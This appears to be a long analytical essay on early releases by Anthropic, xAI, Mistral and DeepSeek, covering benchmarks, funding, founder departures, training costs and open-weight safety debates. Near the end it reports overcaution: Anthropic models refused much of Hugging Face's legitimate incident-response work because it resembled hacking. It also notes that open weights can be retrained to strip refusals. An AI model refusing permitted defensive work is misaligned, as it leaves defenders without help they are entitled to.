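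On 14 March 2023, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* announced two versions, Claude and the faster, cheaper Claude Instant, both offered through a chat interface and an API. OpenAI presented GPT-4 at the same time, and The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* remarks that Claude's launch got a bit lost as a result. Businesses still had to request access, so this was closer to a waitlist than to an open API. Anthropic returned to restricted access for some of its models in 2026.

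### Did holding back slow the race?

The argument for waiting is based on the assumption that a popular chatbot would show other labs how good such models had become and how many people wanted one. Those labs would then launch their own sooner, with less testing. By holding its model back, Anthropic could delay this until someone else released a comparable product.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three months after Amodei's decision by Perrigo's account. Amodei said in the 2026 podcast that the world "probably" gained "a few months". That is about the most it could have gained, and the real figure may be lower, since Anthropic would have needed some time to turn a newly trained model into a product.

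Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard about a chatbot at Anthropic and told their staff to launch one within weeks. If that is right, the unreleased Claude helped bring about the race that Anthropic hoped to delay.

Amodei has compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect, and whoever cooperates alone does worst. Anthropic had no agreement with OpenAI to hold back, so it gave up the lead in consumer chatbots without preventing the race. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

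Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to wait. It had raised $580 million only months earlier and did not urgently need revenue. It may also have lacked the computers to serve a large public. When Claude launched, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had been investing in infrastructure for serving models for several months. Perrigo estimates that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but that estimate relies on hindsight about ChatGPT's popularity. If Anthropic did not expect to give up that much money, its decision to wait showed less restraint than the estimate suggests.

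These explanations don't fully account for the delay. Anthropic could have run a small paid beta in the summer of 2022, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, without needing the capacity to serve millions of users. It would have earned some money and learned from customers. Its decision to wait suggests that its worry about a race was sincere, even if it seemed to be giving up fairly little at the time.

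The March 2023 launch is weak evidence for one motive over another. By then ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between public models and the one Anthropic had held back, and had proved that a market existed. FTX's collapse had also left Anthropic looking for new backers, and news had come out in February that Google had invested about $300 million.

Anthropic soon caught up with the public frontier, and Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. Amodei now argued for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would compete on safety and push others to follow. For example, the company promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, which is some evidence that Anthropic influenced them, though the commitments were voluntary.

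Many people in AI safety had seen Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back a model as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money. Some prominent figures have since broken with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones.

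### What Stanford could measure

Researchers at Stanford University tested an Anthropic model before the public could use one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues on 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, compared 30 models from 12 organisations. Until then, developers had mostly picked their own tests, and the average model had been tested on 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The study raised this to 96%.

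The 16 core scenarios included answering questions, summarising news articles and judging whether a film review was positive. The researchers gave the models the same instructions and typically five worked examples. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to small changes in wording, fairness across groups of people, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

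HELM ranked models by win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. If a model beat 20 of its 29 rivals on one scenario and 26 on another, its win rate over the two would be 79%.

Anthropic's entry, Anthropic-LM v4-s3, had 52 billion parameters and came third on accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which developers could already use through the API, came first. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, came second. Anthropic's model was also in the top three for robustness and fairness. Liang and colleagues thought that training to follow instructions probably explained why it and OpenAI's model did so well. In their disinformation tests, both models were effective at writing realistic headlines to support a given claim.

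This was strong independent evidence that a company less than two years old could build a competitive model, though Anthropic had agreed to take part. The comparison left out some leading models, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, because the researchers had no access to them.

If the model in the study was about as good as the withheld Claude, OpenAI already offered something better on these tests, and releasing Claude would have revealed less than Anthropic feared. But HELM did not list the model as Claude, and Claude may have been stronger. The core scenarios also had little to do with long conversations, which were a large part of ChatGPT's appeal.

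Anthropic's launch announcement in March 2023 included praise from partners that the company said it had chosen "with care", but no benchmark scores. Robin AI's chief executive said that nothing had matched Claude's capabilities. Robin AI had months of experience as a customer, but it was also selling a product built on the model.

### The listing, and the precedent

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The sale raised $81.3 billion, or about $93.5 billion including the additional shares bought by the underwriters, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, when the shares were at around $97. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at about $1.1 trillion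 the next day, when they were at $85. A 12% fall in the share price cannot explain that difference, so the two figures are probably based on different share counts.

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Its seven founders still jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

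Anyone raising money for a new lab can point to Anthropic as one example that success is possible. A small group left the leading lab, raised $124 million without a product and had one of the world's best public models about three years later. Early investors did extremely well, and even late ones made large gains. The investment firm Iconiq has put in more than $6 billion since 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that its stake is now worth more than $26 billion.

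With returns like these, an investor can reasonably join a large seed round for a lab that will probably fail. Suppose a fund buys shares in a new lab valued at $1 billion, and later share sales dilute its stake to a quarter of the original percentage. If the lab reaches $1.1 trillion, the fund makes 275 times its money. It would break even if one such lab in 275 succeeded and the rest became worthless.

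A single success proves only that the odds are above zero. If just one of the 119 neolabs in Leonis Capital's count matched Anthropic and the other 118 fell short, people would cite that one with equal confidence. Anthropic is also a poor sample of what happens to researchers who leave a lab, because it is famous for having succeeded.

Anthropic's circumstances were also unusual. Its founders had led the work on the most capable language model of their day, and they left when very few other teams could build one. New labs now have to compete with Anthropic as well as OpenAI and Google, and frontier training runs have become far more expensive. Anthropic was also lucky in its fundraising, since most of its second round came from an exchange that collapsed seven months later. All seven cofounders have stayed for almost six years, which investors in a new lab cannot count on.

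## xAI: a founding team of twelve and an early-access chatbot

Elon Musk recruited eleven co-founders for xAI in 2023, and all eleven had left by the end of March 2026. He announced the company on 12 July 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reports that its website listed twelve men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. Musk had incorporated the business in Nevada in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful models. Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI backer who had a competing lab, Inflection AI, criticised him for signing it while speeding up his own effort.

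Several of the recruits had already worked on large models, experience that OpenAI's founders could not have hired for in 2015. Their earlier projects included DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode and OpenAI's GPT-4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI*. The best-known researcher was Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, who had written the 2014 paper on Adam with Durk Kingma, later one of OpenAI's first researchers. Adam is a method of adjusting a model's weights that became standard in training. Ross Nordeen had been a programme manager on Tesla's self-driving team and reported directly to Musk, according to Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*.

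The table draws on those reports, on Fortune (2023) and The Decoder (2026) for earlier jobs, and on DoNews' Chinese news feed *xAI* for several of the dates.

| Founder | Before xAI | Left | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | Still in charge | – |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Mid-2024 | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 | Morph, then Math Inc. |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | August 2025 | His own investment firm, then River AI |
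| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | January 2026 | Informal adviser to xAI |
| Tony Wu | Google, Stanford | February 2026 | Not known |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 | Not known |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | February 2026 | Not known |
| Zihang Dai | Google | March 2026 | Epochal |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto | March 2026 | Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | March 2026 | Epochal |
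| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | March 2026 | Not known |

### Money, Memphis and SpaceX

Few new labs have raised as much money as early as xAI. In May 2024 it raised $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of $18 billion, which gave the new investors a quarter of the company. It raised another $6 billion that December. In March 2025 it acquired X, formerly Twitter, in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion. It raised $20 billion more in January 2026, and DoNews lists a $2 billion investment by Tesla in the same month.

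Much of the money went into chips. In 2024 xAI turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI says the work took 122 days, and doubling the number of chips took another 92. At 25% utilisation, 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 47 days. Environmental groups accused xAI of running dozens of gas turbines at the site without permits.

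SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weaker evidence of xAI's worth than a sale to an independent buyer would be, though it was close to the roughly $230 billion reported for the January funding round. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk said the purpose was to build data centres in orbit. In May he dissolved xAI as a separate company and renamed it SpaceXAI. SpaceX has since leased some of its computing capacity to other labs.

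Musk seems to have been unhappy with the results. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on five unnamed insiders, that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind". SpaceX's AI group also laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

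### Why the founders left

Eight of the eleven left between late January and late March 2026, seven of them after SpaceX took over the company in early February. Ordinary turnover would be unlikely to produce so many departures within ten weeks. The founders who explained why they left mostly gave personal or vague reasons.

Yang gave the clearest reason for leaving. He has Lyme disease and said that intense work had brought out the symptoms. Babuschkin left to start a firm that would invest in AI start-ups and safety research. Ba, who had led research and safety, wrote that it was "time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team*. Wu thanked Musk warmly. He left soon after Grok had produced fake nude images of real people for weeks, but The Decoder thought the scandal was probably unrelated to his departure.

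Musk instead explained the departures as part of a restructuring. He announced a reorganisation into four teams in the week that Wu and Ba left. On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. Zhang had overseen image generation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). This suggests that Musk pushed some of the founders out or that they did not want to work for the rebuilt company, but their public farewells don't show which.

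Money probably made leaving easier too. On the common four-year vesting schedule, a founder who joined in March 2023 and left in March 2026 would keep three quarters of the original grant, and SpaceX was about to list its shares. xAI's vesting terms are not public, so this is a guess about motive. But Zhang evidently did not need a salary. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he put $100 million of his own money into Epochal, the company he launched with Dai and Kroiss that November.

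xAI also lost people below the founders. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) counts at least six other researchers who left within a few weeks of Wu and Ba. The company has gone to court over trade secrets that it says departing staff took. Kroiss had led pretraining, where losing expertise hurts a frontier lab most.

Outside investors still valued the xAI connection. Babuschkin's River AI raised $1.1 billion in August 2026, four months after its incorporation (Stanciuc, 2026, *River AI raised $1.1bn*). The company plans to let companies train and keep their own models. Epochal is working on forecasting. Its first product, Time Portal, lets AI agents browse the web as it stood on a past date. In Epochal's own test, agents forecast 347 live questions from prediction markets, then forecast them again weeks later through Time Portal. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, which suggests that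 the archive didn't leak the outcomes, since a leak should have moved the later forecasts towards the right answers.

### Grok-1 and the Hungarian exam

xAI's first release came less than four months after its launch. On 3 November 2023 xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) offered a chatbot to "a limited number of users in the United States", with a waitlist for others. The company called it a very early beta, "the best we could do with 2 months of training". Grok could draw on current posts on X, and xAI advertised a rebellious streak and a willingness to answer questions that other chatbots refused. Early users could judge all that for themselves. For the underlying model, Grok-1, they had to rely mainly on xAI's scores.

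Four of the tests were standard benchmarks. GSM8k consists of school word problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, HumanEval of short programming tasks and MATH of harder school mathematics. These are xAI's figures, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Inflection-1 | Grok-1 | PaLM 2 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 57.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
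| MMLU | 70.0 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 86.4 |
| HumanEval | 48.1 | 35.4 | 63.2 | – | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH | 23.5 | 16.0 | 23.9 | 34.6 | – | 42.5 |
| Hungarian exam | 41 | – | 59 | – | 55 | 68 |

xAI wrote that Grok-1 had surpassed "all other models in its compute class", including GPT-3.5 and Inflection-1. That was generous. Grok-1 tied with Inflection-1 on GSM8k and led it by 0.3 points on MMLU, and its lead over GPT-3.5 on MATH was 0.4 points. Only in programming was it clearly ahead of both. The conditions also varied: Claude 2's MMLU score came from a test in which the model reasoned step by step before answering, whereas Grok-1's did not. Still, a new company had roughly matched the model behind the original ChatGPT within months, and the same table showed plainly how far it was behind GPT-4.

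The four benchmarks were on the web, and xAI conceded that its models might have trained on them by accident. It therefore also tested models on Hungary's national high school finals in mathematics, published at the end of May 2023, after xAI had collected its training data. xAI gave every model the same prompt, marked the papers by hand and said it had made no effort to tune Grok for the exam. Grok-1 and Claude 2 each got a C, and GPT-4 got a B.

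This was a good idea, and few labs had done anything like it for a first model. But it was a single exam, and xAI graded its own model's answers. A few marks of partial credit could account for Grok-1's four-point lead over Claude 2. The reversal from GSM8k, where Claude 2 had led by 25 points, is more interesting. Claude 2 could have trained on problems much like those in GSM8k, so that its score there overstated its ability. It could also be that the Hungarian exam tested somewhat different skills, or that xAI marked Grok-1 leniently. Outsiders could not test these explanations because they did not have the model.

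### From paying users to published weights

In December 2023 xAI opened Grok to American subscribers to X's most expensive tier, about $16 a month. A security tester soon posted a screenshot in which Grok refused a request because it would break OpenAI's usage policy. Babuschkin said that the web was full of ChatGPT's output, that xAI had picked some of it up by accident, and that no OpenAI code had gone into Grok. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside xAI could inspect the training data to confirm it.

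On 17 March 2024 xAI published Grok-1's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Musk had sued OpenAI about two weeks earlier for abandoning its original openness, so the release helped his argument. xAI probably gave up little competitive advantage, since OpenAI and Anthropic already offered better models and xAI announced an improved Grok later that month.

Outsiders could now see that Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts design divided much of the network into eight parts, called experts, and used two of them for each token, so about a quarter of the weights were active at a time. Anyone with suitable hardware could also run the model on new questions, though even at one byte per parameter the weights took up 314 gigabytes and required four of the largest H100s.

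They still could not test the claim about Grok-1's compute class. A common rule of thumb for the compute used in pretraining is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The released weights showed that Grok-1 used roughly 80 billion parameters per token, but xAI did not disclose the number of training tokens. The download was the raw model as it stood when pretraining ended in October 2023, before xAI trained it for conversation. Researchers could test Grok-1's knowledge, but they could not reproduce the behaviour of the chatbot that X's subscribers were paying for, or be confident that they were rerunning the Hungarian exam on the same version of the model.

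### Grok 3 and the majority of 64

In February 2025 xAI launched Grok 3, trained in Memphis, and claimed the lead with charts in which its reasoning versions, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat OpenAI's o3-mini. On AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, Weights & Biases lists launch scores of 93 for Grok 3 and 96 for the smaller Grok 3 mini. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 scored 52% without the reasoning mode, and that the reasoning versions used a "large but unspecified" amount of computation per answer.

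An OpenAI employee objected to xAI's chart for AIME 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Aurora (text to image model)*. The highest Grok scores used consensus@64, a method in which the model attempts each problem 64 times and submits its most common answer. The chart left out the equivalent score for o3-mini.

Taking a model's most common answer over many attempts can raise its score a lot without changing the model. For example, on a 15-question exam, a model might always get nine questions right, always get two wrong, and answer each of the other four correctly half the time, with its mistakes spread over many different numbers. On a single attempt it averages 11 out of 15, or 73%. Over 64 attempts, the correct answer to each of those four questions appears about 32 times, far more often than any wrong answer, so the model scores 13 out of 15, or 87%. The method fails when a model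 keeps making the same mistake, because that mistake becomes the most common answer.

Scoring a model on its most common answer across 64 attempts is acceptable if the lab reports it, and it shows what the model can do with more computation. But voting can correct occasional errors, so the score isn't directly comparable with a rival's score from one attempt. TechCrunch reported that both Grok reasoning versions scored below o3-mini at its high setting on AIME 2025 when only each model's first attempt counted.

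Babuschkin replied for xAI that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. TechCrunch pointed out that those charts had compared OpenAI's models with one another, so his reply did not support the claim that Grok 3 was ahead. The model was still competitive. An early version had taken first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for whichever of two anonymous answers they prefer, and xAI did not control those votes.

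### Grok 4 arrives without a system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world", according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, at a time when xAI was under criticism for antisemitic answers from earlier versions. The main exhibit was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. xAI reported about 25% for Grok 4 alone and 44% for Grok 4 Heavy with tools. Heavy runs several copies of the model on a problem and compares their work, so the comparison raised some of the same difficulties as Grok 3's charts, but this time xAI sold the multi-copy version as a separate product.

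An outside organization, Epoch AI, soon tested Grok 4's mathematical ability. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* found that the model was the best available at "grinding out" answers to medium-hard school competition problems, and close to the best at writing proofs for challenging ones. Epoch was paid for the work but kept editorial control, and its findings had more caveats than Musk's claims.

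xAI published no system card when it launched Grok 4. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors of xAI, some of which had also fallen short: Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, and OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had advised xAI since the company's launch, said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Without the results, outsiders could not judge the tests or tell whether xAI had acted on them.

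xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, along with a risk management policy that it had originally promised for May. The card covered harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, and knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Grok 4 scored well above human experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and xAI said it had added filters to block requests related to biological and chemical weapons. That was the kind of result outsiders had wanted to see in July, when anyone willing to pay could already use the model.

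## Mistral AI and DeepSeek: first models published for download

Mistral AI in Paris and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, both founded in 2023, published the weights of their first models for anyone to download, whereas xAI started with a waitlist. Both companies became well known largely because of these downloadable releases. The American start-up Reflection AI has since tried to follow their example.

### Mistral's seed round and first model

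Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mensch had contributed to DeepMind's Chinchilla language model, and Lample and Lacroix to Meta's first LLaMA language models. By mid-June they had raised a seed round of about €105 million, led by the American firm Lightspeed, but had not yet released a model.

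On 27 September 2023, Mistral posted a magnet link on X without explanation. File-sharing software uses such links to download files from other users' computers. Anyone could use this one to download the weights of Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, without applying for access. Mistral released the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

*Mistral 7B* (2023) reported that Mistral's model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which is almost twice the size, on every benchmark tested. The model also beat the 34-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA on most of them. (Meta had not released a Llama 2 of that size.) On some tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral estimated that a Llama 2 model would need to be more than three times as large to match it. Mristral ran all the tests itself, including those of Meta's models. This made the conditions more consistent than in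 xAI's table for Grok-1, but the company was still evaluating its own model.

Anyone could repeat the comparison, because both companies' models were available to download. *Mistral-C2F* (2024), by another team, lists results on eleven tests, and Mistral 7B beats Llama 2 13B on all of them. Its lead ranges from about 1 to 18 points, with 56% against 50% on MMLU. The team was building its own model on top of Mistral's, so it had some reason to want Mistral's to score well, but its results still support Mistral's main claim.

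The model was also small enough to be useful to people without a data centre. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 14 gigabytes, compared with 314 gigabytes for Grok-1 at one byte. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) chose the model partly because it could run on a consumer laptop.

Mistral began keeping its best models closed within three months of its first release. In December 2023 it published a second model, Mixtral 8x7B, again by posting only a link, but offered the stronger Mistral Medium only through an API. In February 2024 it released Mistral Large, also without public weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. The company needed revenue, and customers could use a downloaded model without paying for it. But in January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers leaked a compressed copy of an older unpublished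 model, as Mensch confirmed on X. Mistral later returned to publishing the weights of its largest models.

### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded using machine learning, paid for DeepSeek and shared its chips with the lab. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and also ran the fund. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that even then Liang put in a controlling share. With this funding, DeepSeek resembles a division of a larger firm more than a typical start-up. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying that money was never DeepSeek's problem, but that bans on exporting advanced chips to China were.

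DeepSeek published its first models for download in November 2023, beginning with one for programming. Its first general model, DeepSeek LLM, came in sizes up to 67 billion parameters and outperformed Llama 2 70B in the company's own tests. Few people outside the field noticed DeepSeek until it released the general model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, both with public weights.

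Mistral's founders had gained their experience at American companies, but DeepSeek recruited mainly in China. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the team was made up mostly of recent graduates of top Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years into their careers.

Zegart and Johnston (2025) of Stanford's Hoover Institution checked this account in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, for all 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to early 2025. They found profiles for 211, of whom 201 had at least one known affiliation.

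| Affiliation | Authors (of 201) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| At a Chinese institution at some point | 197 | 98% |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 | 24% |
| At a US institution in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 people with experience in the United States, 31 had spent only one year there. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can train frontier researchers without sending them abroad. They also disputed the story that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The people who appeared on all five papers, who also numbered 31, had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the authors listed on the system card for OpenAI's o1. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249.

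The affiliation figures are probably roughly right, but the evidence about experience is weaker. OpenAlex can confuse people with the same name, and the study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, a children's hospital and a cancer centre, which seem unlikely affiliations for so many future DeepSeek staff. The study also describes Liang as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas published accounts place his career in China. If OpenAlex sometimes merged a DeepSeek author with a more established namesake, it would have inflated the citation counts and made the team look more international than it was. It could also have made the team look less international, since it would miss someone who studied abroad without publishing there.

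The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report credits 197 people, not all of whom were researchers. Thirty worked only on labelling data and 17 only on business and compliance.

Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had an American affiliation at some point. Thirty-one people were still on every paper. That suggests a stable core, unlike xAI's founding team, though a paper can list people who have already left.

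### The $5.576 million training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of V3's cost. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips. The report lists the GPU hours used in each stage and assumes an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
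| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

With all 2,048 chips running continuously, this would take 57 days. The dollar figure is hypothetical, because DeepSeek used its own cluster and the $2 is an assumed rental price. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

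The report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out:

- salaries
- the purchase of the chips, beyond what the rental price covers
- the cost of collecting and preparing the data
- the training of an R1-series model, whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3

Buying the chips would have cost far more than renting them for two months. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million before networking, buildings and power. DeepSeek could reuse them for later models, so only part of that amount should count toward V3, but a new lab copying the approach would have to obtain the chips first.

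### How people misread the figure

When R1 drew attention to DeepSeek in January 2025, much of the press gave about $6 million as the cost of developing its AI. Readers compared this with the billions that American labs were spending on everything, including staff and data centres. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, reducing the company's value by about $600 billion, according to Zegart and Johnston. TechSpot attributes the market fall to the cost figure, but investors also had other reasons to worry, since R1 was a strong model from a company few of them had heard of.

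The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Overclock3D's *Researchers reveal real development costs of DeepSeek*, compared treating DeepSeek's reported training cost as its total cost to mistaking one line in a product's bill of materials for the cost of the whole product. SemiAnalysis's own report estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with more chips on order. It put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with the chips alone accounting for more than $500 million, and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million.

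Some outlets then overstated the cost. A Deccan Herald headline put the cost of training DeepSeek at $1.3 billion instead of $6 million, but the larger figure was an estimate of all DeepSeek's spending on servers. High-Flyer also used the chips in those servers for trading, and DeepSeek used them to serve customers and train other models, so neither $1.3 billion nor $1.6 billion is the cost of training V3.

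A more useful estimate would include the computing for the research that led to V3. If V3's final run made up 10% to 23% of that computing, as final runs did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the total would be roughly $25 million to $56 million. This is only a guess, because DeepSeek has not published its spending on experiments, but it shows how the original figure could be accurate and still understate what another lab would need to spend.

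### What outsiders could check

Publishing the weights let anyone with enough hardware confirm V3's design. Like Grok-1, the model is a mixture of experts, and it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Outsiders could rerun the benchmarks, try new questions and measure how much computing the model needs to answer them. Other companies could also host it, so customers could judge whether it was cheap to run without relying on DeepSeek's own prices.

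The design also provides a check on the claimed training time. DeepSeek says it used 14.8 trillion tokens, and the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. That is 35% of the H100's standard peak, at the top of the range Denain and Wu assume. This rate is plausible, particularly because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which these chips handle faster.

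*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used different formulas and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The paper concluded that V3 was consistent with the known scaling laws. Other developers' figures, given below from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), also make the claim look less extraordinary.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Chip-hours | Chip |
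|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 5 billion | 2.1 million | H100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 2.8 million | H800 |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | About 6 million | H200 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 30.8 million | H100 |

Training Llama 3.1 took 11 times as many chip-hours as training V3 and used 11 times as many parameters for each token, on a similar amount of text. Most of V3's saving in chip-hours therefore came from using only a small part of a large model for each token. DeepSeek still had to make such a model perform well, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1.

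These checks show that the reported hours are credible but don't prove them. The weights don't record how many tokens DeepSeek used, how many chips it had or how many experiments failed. Nor can outsiders tell from them where the training data came from. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but outsiders could not confirm or rule this out from the weights.

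Mistral did not disclose its training data either. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) used only articles published after Mistral 7B's release, to be sure the model had not seen them in training. Anyone who has the weights can use this method, but it cannot show whether the developer's original benchmark scores were contaminated.

### Weights that nobody can recall

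The main safety objection to publishing weights is that the developer cannot take them back. A lab can release a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it. They can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, so even careful safety training may not last.

*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's approach leaves downstream users to enforce safety. Some users prefer a model with fewer restrictions. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), a study of models' attitudes to risk, chose Mistral 7B mainly because it had received less ethics training than GPT-4 or Llama 2. The study's purpose was harmless, but a model with less ethics training would also appeal to someone who wanted help with a crime.

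Defenders of open weights see permanence as an advantage. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". His customers had recent reason to worry about losing access, because in June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. A bank or hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers could have kept using it through such a suspension.

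Open models can also help people defend computer systems. During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's team first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral argued in its October 2026 launch post for Large 4 that such refusals hold back defenders while attackers find ways around them.

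This is a good argument for having some capable open models, but it doesn't answer the objection. A model that never refuses defenders will also help attackers, and Mistral has a commercial interest in playing this down. How much harm a release can do depends largely on what people can already download. Mistral 7B was far weaker than the best closed models of 2023, so the risk from publishing it was fairly low. Publishing the first open model to reach a new level of hacking skill would be riskier, because it would give attackers that skill.

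Mistral seems to accept part of the objection. It offered a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 but held back the weights until 29 October. Meanwhile, cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. Three weeks is a short time to find serious problems, but it is far better to look for them before releasing the weights, because the release cannot be reversed.

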